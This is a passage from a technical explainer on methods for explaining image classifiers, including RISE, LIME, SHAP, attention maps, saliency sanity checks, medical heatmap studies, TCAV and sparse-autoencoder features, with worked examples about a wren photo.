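In symbols, for N masks M_1 to M_N and a photo I,

S(λ) ≈ 1/(E[M] · N) × Σ_i f(I ⊙ M_i) · M_i(λ)

where λ is a pixel and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. A pixel's value is the average score over the masked photos in which that pixel is visible. (*Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that this is exact only if one ignores the blended edges.) The coarse grid keeps the number of possible masks manageable and avoids a problem with masking single pixels, which can change the score erratically. In one of Petsiuk and colleagues' examples, a network had reported a cow in a photo of sheep, and the map for "cow" picked out the one black sheep.

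RISE gives an unimportant pixel the average score over all masks, rather than zero. In the invented wren photo, the eyebrow contributes 0.7 to the margin, the reeds 0.3 and the body nothing. If hiding a region only removes its contribution, and RISE is set to explain the margin, the eyebrow gets 0.7 plus half of 0.3, or 0.85. The reeds get 0.3 plus half of 0.7, or 0.65. The body gets 0.5, the average margin over all masks. Only the differences between regions are meaningful, so a colour scale that starts at zero would make the irrelevant body look fairly important.

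### LIME and Shapley values

LIME also hides random parts of the photo, but it fits a simple model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide the photo into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels, and grey out random subsets of them. They then look for a linear formula g that predicts the classifier's output from a list z′ of which superpixels are visible, by minimising

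Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is a masked photo, f(z) is the classifier's output for it, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as z becomes less like the original. Limiting the number of superpixels used in g keeps the explanation short. A superpixel's brightness in the heatmap is its coefficient in g, which estimates how much showing that superpixel raises the output among photos close to the original.

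LIME's heatmap depends on how the software divides the photo into superpixels. If one superpixel contains both the eyebrow and the brown crown, taking more samples will not separate their effects. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) treats the segmentation and the fill colour as choices that LIME's user has to make. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge that patches of any shape cannot explain some behaviour, such as a model labelling every sepia photo "retro".

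Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff fairly among players who cooperated to earn it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to model explanations under the name SHAP. For M regions, the value of region i is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × (f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S))

where S runs over every set of regions that leaves out i, and f(S) is the output when only S is visible. This is the average change in output when region i is revealed, taken over every order in which the regions could appear. In the wren example each region always adds the same amount, so the Shapley values are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. If the margin instead rose by 1.0 only when both the eyebrow and the reeds were visible, each would complete the pair in half of the orders and get 0.5.

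Like integrated gradients, Shapley values add up to the change in output, but they can divide it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs, with baseline values (0, 0) and input values (1, 3). Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input because it alone limits the result, while Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

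Computing Shapley values exactly for M regions requires the output for all 2^M sets of visible regions. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's approximation, samples some of the sets and fits a linear formula, as LIME does. LIME gives more weight to photos with little hidden, while Kernel SHAP gives the most weight to photos that are either almost complete or almost entirely hidden. Lundberg and Lee proved that only their weights yield Shapley values, and that LIME's can produce contributions that do not add up to the output.

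The methods differ enormously in the work they require for one photo:

| Method | Runs of the network | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 1 forward, 1 backward | Gradients |
| Grad-CAM | 1 forward, 1 partial backward | Gradients and feature maps |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 forward and backward | Gradients |
| LIME | 1,000 by default | Outputs |
| RISE | 4,000 (VGG-16) or 8,000 (ResNet-50) | Outputs |
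| Kernel SHAP | As many as the user samples | Outputs |
| Exact Shapley values, 50 regions | 2^50, about 10^15 | Outputs |

In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues needed about 10 minutes to explain one prediction by Inception, a large network of the time, using LIME. Faster hardware has since made LIME and RISE far more practical, but it can't make the exact Shapley calculation feasible.

### Photos unlike any in training

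A classifier trained on ordinary photos has probably never seen a wren with grey blocks over its face. Its score may drop because the photo looks strange rather than because the eyebrow is missing. Masks can also create false evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval patch of a photo on a plain background might look like a balloon to the classifier. They found this problem less severe with a blurred background, which avoids sharp edges.

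The baseline problem arises here too, because every hidden region has to be filled with something. Even RISE has a baseline, as *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) points out, because multiplying by a mask amounts to using a constant image as one.

In principle, SHAP avoids an arbitrary fill. Lundberg and Lee define the output for a partly hidden photo as the average prediction over everything the hidden parts could plausibly be. Since that average is hard to compute, they approximate it by assuming that the hidden parts are independent of the visible ones, which is plainly untrue of neighbouring regions in a photo. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) instead replaces LIME's grey with content from a model that paints in missing regions. The resulting photos look more natural,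 but a good painting model may use the reeds and the rest of the bird to paint the white eyebrow back in above the eye, restoring the evidence that the fill was meant to remove.

### Vision transformers

Gradient maps, integrated gradients and the perturbation methods work on a vision transformer without modification. Grad-CAM has to be adapted, because a transformer has no convolutional feature maps. Nguyen and colleagues consider CAM-based methods unsuitable for this reason, but Cedro and Chlebus describe a common workaround: take the patch vectors at a normalisation layer in the last block and arrange them in a grid. The layer must come before the final self-attention step, because after it the patch vectors no longer affect the classification token and their gradients are zero. Even a suitable layer gives a blurred heatmap, because self-attention has already mixed information from different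 patches.

Transformers appear to make heatmaps easier to compute, because the classification token's self-attention weights for the 196 patches already form a 14 × 14 picture. Attention rollout combines attention weights across layers to estimate how information flows through the whole network.

But an attention weight measures only how much of a patch's vector goes into the mixture, not how that vector affects the score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classification token gives the reeds a weight of 0.8 and the eyebrow 0.2, and that at full weight the reeds' vector would add 0.1 to the margin and the eyebrow's would add 3.0. The reeds then contribute 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and the eyebrow 0.2 × 3.0 = 0.6. An attention map would be four times as bright on the reeds, although the eyebrow contributes 7.5 times as much to the margin. Attention weights also have no sign and are not specific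 to a class, so the same map would have to explain both Marsh Wren and House Wren. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, adds that rollout assumes information flows linearly and ignores the non-linear steps between layers.

Researchers still disagree about how far these objections go. *There is More to Attention* (2025) describes both sides and tries to improve attention maps by filtering them statistically. Jain and Wallace argued in 2019 that attention weights are unfaithful because shuffling them often leaves predictions unchanged. Bibal and colleagues replied in 2022 that attention can be one explanation even if it isn't the only one. Their reply is reasonable if the question is where the network gathered information, but it doesn't help a birdwatcher who wants to know why the label was Marsh Wren and not House Wren.

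The main alternative starts from the class score and works backwards. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the score among the values in the last layer, then divides each share among the values that produced it, and so on down to the image. In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), Chefer, Gur and Wolf adapted this to transformers, where a naive division would not preserve the total through self-attention. A bright patch in their maps receives a large share of the class score under the chosen rules. The rules are also a weakness, because relevance propagation can give different maps for two networks that compute exactly the same function, as Sundararajan and colleagues showed.

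Even so, class-specific methods seem clearly better than rollout. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) removed the 196 patches one at a time, in order of importance, and scored each method by how well its order predicted the effect on the output. On ImageNet, rollout scored 0.27 and relevance propagation 0.34. On a two-class set from the VOC photo collection, the scores were 0.15 and 0.40. BiCAM, the paper's own method, scored highest on both datasets.

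### What recent reviews recommend

*HiLRP* (2026) compared 14 methods on 10 architectures and found that no existing method was reliable on all families of vision transformer. For example, attention-based methods assume that the network has a classification token and explicit attention weights, which some newer designs lack. The paper was introducing a rival method, so the comparison may be biased towards finding failures, but a user can easily check whether a given network meets a method's assumptions.

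*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses RISE as a control, with 4,000 masks on an 8 × 8 grid. RISE needs only the network's outputs, so a method that reads internal values gains nothing from them unless it is more faithful than RISE. Elisha and colleagues recommend choosing the map to fit the user's question, and Nguyen and colleagues advise supplementing heatmaps with concepts or prototypes.

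Cedro and Chlebus recommend examining explanations while choosing a classifier, instead of after settling on the most accurate one. They compared 11 networks on pet photos and chest X-rays, measuring how well five kinds of heatmap matched regions that people had marked. Larger networks did not reliably produce better-matching maps, and some networks predicted well even though their maps barely overlapped the marked regions. A poor match could mean that the map is wrong, or that it correctly shows the network relying on something outside the marked region.

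## What a heatmap does and does not show about a model

Someone who sees bright reeds in a heatmap of the wren photo might infer that the classifier used the reeds, and therefore that it would have given a different label without them. A doctor who sees a bright patch over the diseased part of the lung in a heatmap of an X-ray might also infer that the diagnosis is probably right. Researchers have tested each of these inferences, as well as the underlying assumption that the heatmap depends on what the network has learned.

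### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested that assumption by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, from the layer nearest the scores down towards the pixels. They computed a new heatmap after each step. By the end, nothing the network had learned remained, so any heatmap that had explained the trained network should have looked quite different.

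Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation did not. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient map that sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the network. Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied these fine-grained maps with Grad-CAM's coarse ones to make Guided Grad-CAM, which also failed the test. The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines without access to any classifier.

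Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In one example, a photo of a junco, the bird's outline was still visible after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of the network. With signs included, the correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the pixels' absolute values stayed similar. The outline survives because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so a pale bird shows up against a black baseline almost whatever the gradients are. A viewer who sees only absolute values could easily miss that the map no longer means anything.

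In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a new network on them. The network memorised the labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on its training images, but did no better than chance on new ones. For a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still gave positive values to most of the digit. The researchers thought an analyst could also mistake this network's integrated-gradients maps for legitimate explanations.

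*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result of the weight test depends on the images. If a photo contains one object on a plain background, even a map from a random network may mark the object, because there is little else to mark. The revised test uses images with several objects, only one of which determines the label, so researchers know where a correct map should be bright. Guided backpropagation and the ordinary gradient map both passed this test. This makes the 2018 verdict on guided backpropagation less secure, though the paper does not dispute the principle that a map independent of a model cannot explain that model.

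A heatmap can pass a weight-scrambling test and still mark the object poorly. Cedro and Chlebus scrambled ten randomly chosen layers of several networks trained on pet photos and measured the change in each map as one minus the absolute correlation between old and new. This change ranged from 0.53 to 0.998 across five heatmap methods, so all the maps depended on the weights, but many were barely better than chance at marking the pet.

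### From a bright region to a different answer

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, with some of the most respected heatmap methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, we cannot in general infer from a bright region that changing it would change the model's answer. The theorem covers every method with two properties. The first is completeness, which means that the values it assigns to features add up to the change in output from the baseline. The second is a kind of linearity. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the value it would get if its function were the whole model.

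A toy classifier with a single input shows the problem. The input is the whiteness of the stripe above the bird's eye, from 0 to 1. The photo has a value of 0.8 and the baseline is 0. With only one input, completeness fixes the attribution as the margin at 0.8 minus the margin at 0. Here are three invented models, with straight lines between the points:

| Model | Margin at 0 (baseline) | Margin at 0.6 | Margin at 0.8 (photo) | Margin at 1.0 | Attribution |
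|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| B | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |

The stripe gets the same attribution in models A and B, but making the stripe slightly whiter raises the margin in A and lowers it in B. In model C the stripe gets zero attribution, which most people would read as "not used", although the margin is as sensitive to the stripe as in A and B.

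The theorem generalises this example. Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls when one feature increases slightly, and she may use the attribution in any way she likes. Let sensitivity be the rate at which she correctly detects a fall, and specificity the rate at which she correctly detects a rise, each taken for the model that is hardest for her. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

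Someone who ignores the heatmap and flips a coin gets a sensitivity and specificity of 0.5 each. Someone who always answers "falls" gets a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. No use of the attribution can beat such guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues prove this by showing that, for any behaviour near the photo and any attribution value, some model has both. They construct it by leaving the function unchanged near the photo and altering it further away until the attribution has the chosen value.

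The proof assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes the user cares about, which is nearly always true of a black image. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes the bent functions, which is true of ordinary neural networks of reasonable size. If the user knew that the model was linear, the attribution would identify its behaviour correctly. The theorem also does not apply to the gradient map, which reliably detects sensitivity to sufficiently small changes because a gradient measures that sensitivity directly.

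Bilodeau and colleagues give two replies to the objection that the theorem concerns the worst case and that training may not produce such awkward functions. First, they prove that for a simple family of curves with one random coefficient, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. Second, they ran experiments on eight standard datasets, retraining ten networks for each. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attribution predicted the effect. On images, integrated gradients, SHAP, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME all did about as well as random guessing.

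The image experiment is weaker evidence against attributions than it sounds, because each feature was a single pixel. A birdwatcher wants to know about a bird's eyebrow, which covers many pixels and affects the score much more than a single pixel does. The theorem also applies to groups of features, but these experiments do not measure how often attributions mislead about whole regions in practice.

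Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model many times to find out. To learn whether a whiter stripe would raise the margin, for example, the user can make copies of the image with increasingly white stripes and record the margin for each. They found that this direct approach can outperform many of the more complex attribution methods.

### Deletion, insertion and localisation

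Researchers also grade heatmaps by changing the photo. In a deletion test, software removes pixels from the photo, starting with those brightest on the heatmap, and records the probability of the class as it goes. If the heatmap is good, the probability falls quickly, which gives a small area under the probability curve. An insertion test starts with an empty or blurred image and adds the photo's pixels in the same order, so a good heatmap makes the probability rise quickly.

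Localisation tests compare the map with a region that a person has marked. The pointing game counts a hit if the map's highest point falls inside the region. Relevance rank accuracy uses more of the map. If the marked region G contains K pixels, and P is the set of the K brightest pixels on the map, then

accuracy = |P ∩ G| / K

A map can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. Take the invented classifier that relies on the reeds and ignores the eyebrow. With two classes, its margins of 1.0 with the reeds and −0.5 without them correspond to probabilities of 0.73 and 0.38. If the marked region is the bird, the scores come out like this:

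| Map | Probability after removing the bright region | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|
| Bright on the reeds | 0.38 | Miss |
| Bright on the head | 0.73 | Hit |

The deletion test measures how faithful a heatmap is to the model, whereas the pointing game measures how plausible the heatmap looks to a person. A localisation score such as the pointing game's measures faithfulness only if the classifier is known to use the marked region. A method can also score well on other metrics and still fail a randomisation test. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM both fail it, although *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, notes that they had performed better than other methods on earlier metrics.

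Deletion tests share a weakness with the perturbation methods, because both use edited photos unlike any in training. Elisha and colleagues mostly used black pixels but found the same trends with blurring, noise and other fills, which suggests that comparisons between methods don't depend heavily on the fill. They also point out that the usual tests track only one class, so a map that marks the wren's body could score well without showing why the bird is not a House Wren. To test for this, they track the difference between the two classes' probabilities as they remove pixels.

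### Larger networks and better maps

Larger networks might learn features closer to the ones people use, and so produce heatmaps that match marked regions better. Cedro and Chlebus tested this with nine convolutional networks and two vision transformers, which had between 6.9 million and 303 million weights. Each network answered a yes-or-no question about images from one of three collections: chest X-rays of Covid patients, pet photos, and chest X-rays of people with pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). They scored 600 images for each combination of network and heatmap method.

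Of 90 statistical comparisons between networks of different sizes in the same family, 48 showed no significant difference. The largest network did better in 11, and in the other 31 a smaller network did as well or better. Most of the differences were tiny even when statistically significant. Training a network first on another large collection, either of everyday photos or of chest X-rays, did not consistently help either. It improved the maps in 15 of 60 comparisons, and in another 15 the network trained from scratch did as well or better.

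Larger networks did not always predict better in this study, so it does not cleanly test how maps change as networks become more capable. On the pneumothorax images, the largest transformer had a 0.80 chance of ranking a diseased X-ray above a healthy one, compared with 0.86 for the 18-layer ResNet. The largest network was also less than half the size of the largest original vision transformer from 2020.

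The accuracy scores need a baseline, because a method that ranked the pixels at random would still have a relevance rank accuracy equal, on average, to the share of the image that the marked region covers.

| Images | Chance level | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid X-rays | 0.18 | 0.195 | 0.377 |
| Pet photos | 0.30 | 0.293 | 0.458 |
| Pneumothorax X-rays | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.033 |

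The pneumothorax scores are near zero, as Cedro and Chlebus say, but the best of them is more than twice the chance level. Although the pet scores are much higher, the worst of them is no better than chance. Even in the best pneumothorax map, about 97% of the brightest pixels fall outside the marked area, so a doctor could not use it to find the pneumothorax.

Cedro and Chlebus's second measure averages the share of positive values that fall inside the marked region and the share of negative values that fall outside it. Grad-CAM maps have no negative values, so the second share is always zero. On the pet photos, a completely uniform positive map would put about 30% of its values inside the region and score 0.15. Grad-CAM scores from 0.155 to 0.225, so its lowest score is barely better than a uniform map's. Cedro and Chlebus conclude that these scores are clearly above the baseline, but they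 set that baseline at zero.

### Chest X-rays and radiologists

Some clinics already use heatmaps to check the output of diagnostic software. In a 2022 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and colleagues compared how well seven heatmap methods and human experts located ten conditions on X-rays. The heatmaps were consistently worse than the radiologists, according to Eurasia Review's *Common Approach To Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready For Prime Time*. Rajpurkar concluded that the heatmaps were not reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions. *XBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that combine X-rays with text, also found that heatmaps often miss small or fine-grained abnormalities.

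In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested two plain classifiers, a DenseNet and a vision transformer, on the radiologists' benchmark. On 520 findings, the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the marked region 57.5% of the time for the DenseNet and 38.1% for the transformer. When radiologists were asked to mark the most representative point, it fell inside the region 88.8% of the time. The results depended heavily on the condition. Across two other collections, the DenseNet's maps found 96.4% of enlarged hearts but only 5.3% of cases of thickened lining around the lung. An enlarged heart is large and in a predictable place, so the high figure may have little to do with the maps' precision.

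A heatmap that misses the disease could still be useful if it helped doctors spot wrong diagnoses. Chapagai and colleagues tested this on 303,768 decisions per classifier, using images from the American hospital that supplied the training images, another American hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. For each decision, they divided the chest's share of the heatmap's total strength by its share of the image area. If low ratios were more common among false alarms, the ratio could serve as a warning.

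The ratio mostly could not separate true alarms from false ones. For the DenseNet at the training hospital, it scored 0.484 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing. The classifier's own confidence, measured by how far its score lay from the alarm threshold, scored 0.646. In Hanoi the ratio was more informative, at 0.618, but confidence still did better, at 0.685. Keeping only the more confident half of the DenseNet's alarms in Hanoi would have reduced the share of false ones from 56.6% to 42.1%, compared with 50.3% for keeping the half with the highest ratios.

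Combining the heatmap with the classifier's confidence did not help either. At the training hospital, after accounting for confidence, wrong alarms were slightly more likely when the map was more concentrated on the chest. In Hanoi the relationship was reversed, so a detector fitted at the training hospital performed worse in Hanoi with the heatmap than without it. Both classifiers' Grad-CAM maps had passed the weight-scrambling test.

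The ratio is a crude measure, because a map scores well if it is bright anywhere on the chest. Fewer than 3% of the DenseNet's alarms had a map less concentrated there than a uniform one, so there were few obviously bad maps to catch. A finer measure might work better. But in networks that end in average pooling, a class activation map is the class score broken up by position, so it cannot be an independent check on that score.

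### Average anatomy

A heatmap can highlight the right part of an X-ray simply because disease usually appears there. Researchers at IIIT Hyderabad, an Indian technology institute, examined this possibility in a study accepted at MICCAI 2026, a medical imaging conference. They tested four vision-language models: MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5. These models produce text about an image, so the results do not transfer directly to classifiers that choose from a fixed list of labels.

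*Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* ("Medical AI has learned to draw beautiful heatmaps"), a 2026 report on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes a study that compared models' attention heatmaps with regions marked by radiologists, and also with templates that showed where each abnormality appears on average, regardless of the patient's X-ray. According to the report, the models did no better than the templates on typical cases. Only the atypical cases, where the abnormality was not in its usual place, showed that MAIRA-2 and MedGemma were locating it from the image. A localisation score averaged over mostly typical patients would hide this difference.

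The New Indian Express reports that the models' heatmaps also became less accurate when the researchers removed diagnostic information. Syed Faizan, the principal investigator, suggested that the models may produce a diagnosis first and then use it to place the heatmaps.

MAIRA-2's maps had the best overlap with the marked regions, but in an experiment with 124 cases, two radiologists preferred MedGemma's. The researchers think this is because a radiologist also needs to see the area around an abnormality to judge its extent, so a broader map may be more useful than a tight one. Two readers are too few to settle which model's maps doctors would prefer. Neither ranking shows which maps are more faithful to the model, because both measure agreement with radiologists.

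Other work suggests that the problem is common in medical models of this type. *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?*, presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, examined eight of them and found that they often did not base their answers on clinically relevant regions. With everyday photos, however, similar models can base their answers on the relevant regions.

### Following up a surprising region

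Heatmaps are useful for suggesting what to test. In *Cross-modal triage network* (2026), experts graded 116 heatmaps from a system that sorts chest X-rays by urgency. They judged 54.3% of the maps acceptable, but 31 maps (26.7%) missed the disease completely. Most of those 31 highlighted medical hardware, such as pacemaker leads. Patients with pacemakers are often seriously ill, so a system could plausibly learn to treat the leads as a sign of urgency. But the leads may light up only because they contrast sharply with the surrounding tissue.

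A researcher can distinguish these possibilities by painting the leads out of the X-ray, running the system again and seeing whether the urgency changes. She should also paint out a patch of the same size elsewhere, since any edit might disturb the system, and repeat both edits on many X-rays with more than one kind of fill. If removing the leads changes the urgency much more than removing the other patches, the system is probably using the leads. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) used a similar test, masking the region that a radiologist had marked and counting how many answers changed.

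The same procedure would have exposed the misleading Grad-CAM maps of the network that could not use the bottom of the image, because editing the animal in the blocked strip would not have changed any class score. It is less likely to catch a map that is dark where it should be bright, because people are unlikely to test a region that the map doesn't highlight. A birdwatcher who worries about reeds should edit them even if the heatmap leaves them dark.

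## Concepts found inside a trained model

To find out what a classifier responded to in a bright region of a heatmap, researchers look for concepts in the network's feature vectors. They usually assume a concept corresponds to a direction. If the feature vectors of photos with a white eyebrow tend to lie further along some direction than those of photos without one, that direction can stand for "white eyebrow".

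In an invented example, feature vectors have only two numbers and the "white eyebrow" direction is v = (0.6, 0.8). A photo with the features (2, 1) lies 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0 units along v, which measures how strongly the concept is present. The concept's importance is measured separately, by how much the margin changes when the features move one unit along v. If the margin is 0.5 times the first feature plus 0.25 times the second, it rises by 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.5.

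### Testing a concept with examples

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method called TCAV, for "testing with concept activation vectors", that finds the direction from example images:

1. Collect images that show the concept and a set of random images. For some concepts, Kim and colleagues used only 30 images from a search engine.
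2. Run both sets through the network and record the values at one inner layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of values. The concept activation vector, v, has length 1, is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the concept images.
4. For each photo x of the class, compute the directional derivative, which is the rate at which the class score changes as the layer's values move along v.
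5. Report the share of photos for which this derivative is positive.

If f(x) holds the layer's values and h turns them into the class score, the derivative is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

If someone tests "white eyebrow" on 100 Marsh Wren photos and the derivative is positive for 80, the TCAV score is 0.8.

TCAV counts only the sign of each derivative, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that the eyebrow accounts for 80% of the Marsh Wren score, that it is visible in 80 photos, or that it matters more than a concept with a score of 0.6. If the derivative were 0.01 in 80 photos and −1.0 in the other 20, the TCAV score would be 0.8, although the average derivative would be about −0.19. Similarly, in Shukla's zebra comparison, "stripes" had a higher TCAV score than "grassland", but this doesn't show that stripes had the larger effect. Like a gradient map, TCAV can also miss a concept whose effect on the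 score has levelled off.

The TCAV score also depends on the layer. In a ResNet, only average pooling and a linear head follow the last grid of features, so the derivative at that layer is the same for every photo and the score can only be 0 or 1. A score in between, such as 0.8, can only come from an earlier layer, where the non-linear steps after it make the derivative vary between photos.

Any set of images yields a vector, even a set chosen at random. To catch meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues typically repeat the training 500 times with different random images and test whether the average score differs from 0.5. This test is fairly easy to pass. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 would be enough.

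A vector can pass the test and still encode something other than its label. Kim and colleagues built a "CEO" vector and used it to sort photos of stripes. The three top-ranked photos showed pinstripes, perhaps because the CEOs in the example images wore suits. Similarly, if most of the "white eyebrow" examples show Marsh Wrens among reeds, the vector will partly encode reeds. A partial remedy is to train the separator on two related concepts, such as "white eyebrow" and "white throat", instead of on one concept and random images.

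### Finding concepts without choosing them first

TCAV can only test concepts that someone thinks of. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, which finds candidate concepts automatically. ACE cuts photos of one class into segments at three scales, passes each segment through the network and uses k-means clustering to group segments that produce similar values inside the network. It then discards outliers and gives each group a TCAV score.

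In a network trained on ImageNet, the most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. The researchers checked 50 of the training photos and found a jersey in 48. Few people would have thought to test jerseys, which is a good argument for discovering concepts automatically. The groups of image segments that formed the concepts also looked coherent to people. Given six segments, 30 participants picked the odd one out 99% of the time, compared with 97% for hand-labelled concepts. They agreed less about what to call the groups, with an average of 56% using the most common word or a synonym.

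Clustering puts each segment in one group, but a patch of a photo can contain several concepts. Non-negative matrix factorisation allows for this. Let A be a table of the network's inner values, with one row per patch and one column per channel. The method looks for two smaller tables, with no negative entries, such that

A ≈ U W

Each row of W is a concept direction, and U records how much of each concept every patch contains. CRAFT, which Thomas Fel and colleagues published in 2023, finds concepts this way, then draws heatmaps showing where each concept appears in a single photo.

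Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, used the same factorisation to extract six concepts for each ImageNet class. They found the image crop that best matched each concept, combined the six crops into one picture and gave it to the network. With concepts from the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50, the network classified the picture correctly for 94.1% of the classes. The rate was still 71.0% when the crops came only from photos that the network had assigned to other classes. For example, it labelled a picture "basketball" when the crops came from photos it had labelled as a balloon, a racket, a wooden spoon and various other balls. With concepts from an earlier layer, this stricter test succeeded for only 30.0% of the classes. Success shows that the six concepts are enough to produce the label, but the network may still rely on something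 else in ordinary photos.

The concepts for a class may also fail to distinguish it from a similar class. The concepts for Alaskan malamute and Siberian husky looked almost identical, and the model gave the stacked malamute picture a probability of only 0.14 for malamute. When Herdt and Otero Baguer extracted concepts that separated malamutes from huskies, the probability rose to 0.50. Similarly, a list of concepts for Marsh Wren could describe wrens in general and not explain why the model didn't choose House Wren.

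### Sparse autoencoders

Six concepts per class are easy to read but can't cover everything a network represents. Looking at single units doesn't solve the problem, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because networks store more features than they have units, so the features have to share units.

A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to separate them. It converts a patch's feature vector, x, into a much longer list of activations, a, nearly all of which are zero, and then rebuilds the vector from that list:

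a = TopK(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + Σ_j a_j d_j

TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training uses no labels and adjusts E, b, c and the vectors d_j to minimise the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖². Other versions add a penalty, λ Σ_j |a_j|, instead of fixing the number of active values. Each d_j is a dictionary feature, a direction that the autoencoder can add to its reconstruction. Since only a few can be active at once, training favours directions that represent recurring patterns, such as a pale stripe or a vertical stem.

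If the classifier averages its patches and has a linear head, a feature's importance is its contribution to the margin, a_j × (w · d_j). Here a_j is the feature's average activation, d_j is its direction, and w holds the weights for the margin. In the invented wren photo, w · d_j is 0.5 for both "white eyebrow" and "reeds", so their activations of 1.4 and 0.6 contribute 0.7 and 0.3. If non-linear steps follow the layer, researchers can replace w with the gradient, but the result is then approximate.

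The part of the feature vector that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct also affects the margin, but it doesn't appear on the list. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, trained autoencoders on six vision transformers, with 3,840 or 7,680 features each and 38 active per patch. The autoencoders failed to reconstruct between 10% and 29% of the variance in the transformers' feature vectors.

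A dictionary feature starts out with only a number. A person can name it after looking at the photos that activate it most. If the network matches images with text, as CLIP does, software can also name the feature by comparing its vector d_j with the text vectors of many words and choosing the closest. Either way, the name is a hypothesis, because a feature named "white eyebrow" from nine photos might respond to any pale stripe, including a reed.

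The dictionary also changes from one training run to the next. Colin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder for each network from a different random start. They counted a feature as stable if the second dictionary contained a direction with a cosine similarity above 0.5, which is an angle of less than 60 degrees. Even by this lenient standard, only about half of the features for CLIP and DINOv3 were stable, although the share reached 83.7% for DINOv2. An analyst who finds a "white eyebrow" feature should therefore check that it reappears in another training run before treating it as part of the classifier.

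### Whether people can understand the features

Earlier studies tested whether people understand a network's features by showing them examples of high and low activation for a feature, then asking which of two other images activates it. Colin and colleagues repeated this test but replaced the high-activation examples with images that ranked in the middle for activation, which contain almost no information about the feature. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, presumably by ruling out the image that looked like the low-activation examples. Because this advantage differs between networks, the earlier studies' scores can't be used to rank them.

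The new study used two tasks, neither of them multiple-choice. Participants saw a synthetic image that strongly activates a feature, nine real photos that also strongly activate it, and RISE heatmaps showing where it fires in those photos. In the first task, they clicked where they expected the feature to fire in a new photo. The researchers scored each click against that photo's RISE heatmap, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is the map's peak. In the second task, participants described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers measured how well each description matched the photos and how much participants agreed with one another.

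To compare similar features across networks, the researchers took one photo from each of 559 broad categories and selected the three features that mattered most to each network's prediction. They analysed about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks.

| Network | Training | Localisability | Agreement | Confidence | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled photos | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 | 64.6% |
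| ViT-B | Labelled photos | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 | 80.4% |
| DINOv2 | Photos alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 | 83.7% |
| DINOv3 | Photos alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 | 50.7% |
| CLIP | Photos and text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 | 50.1% |
| SigLIP | Photos and text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 | 76.6% |

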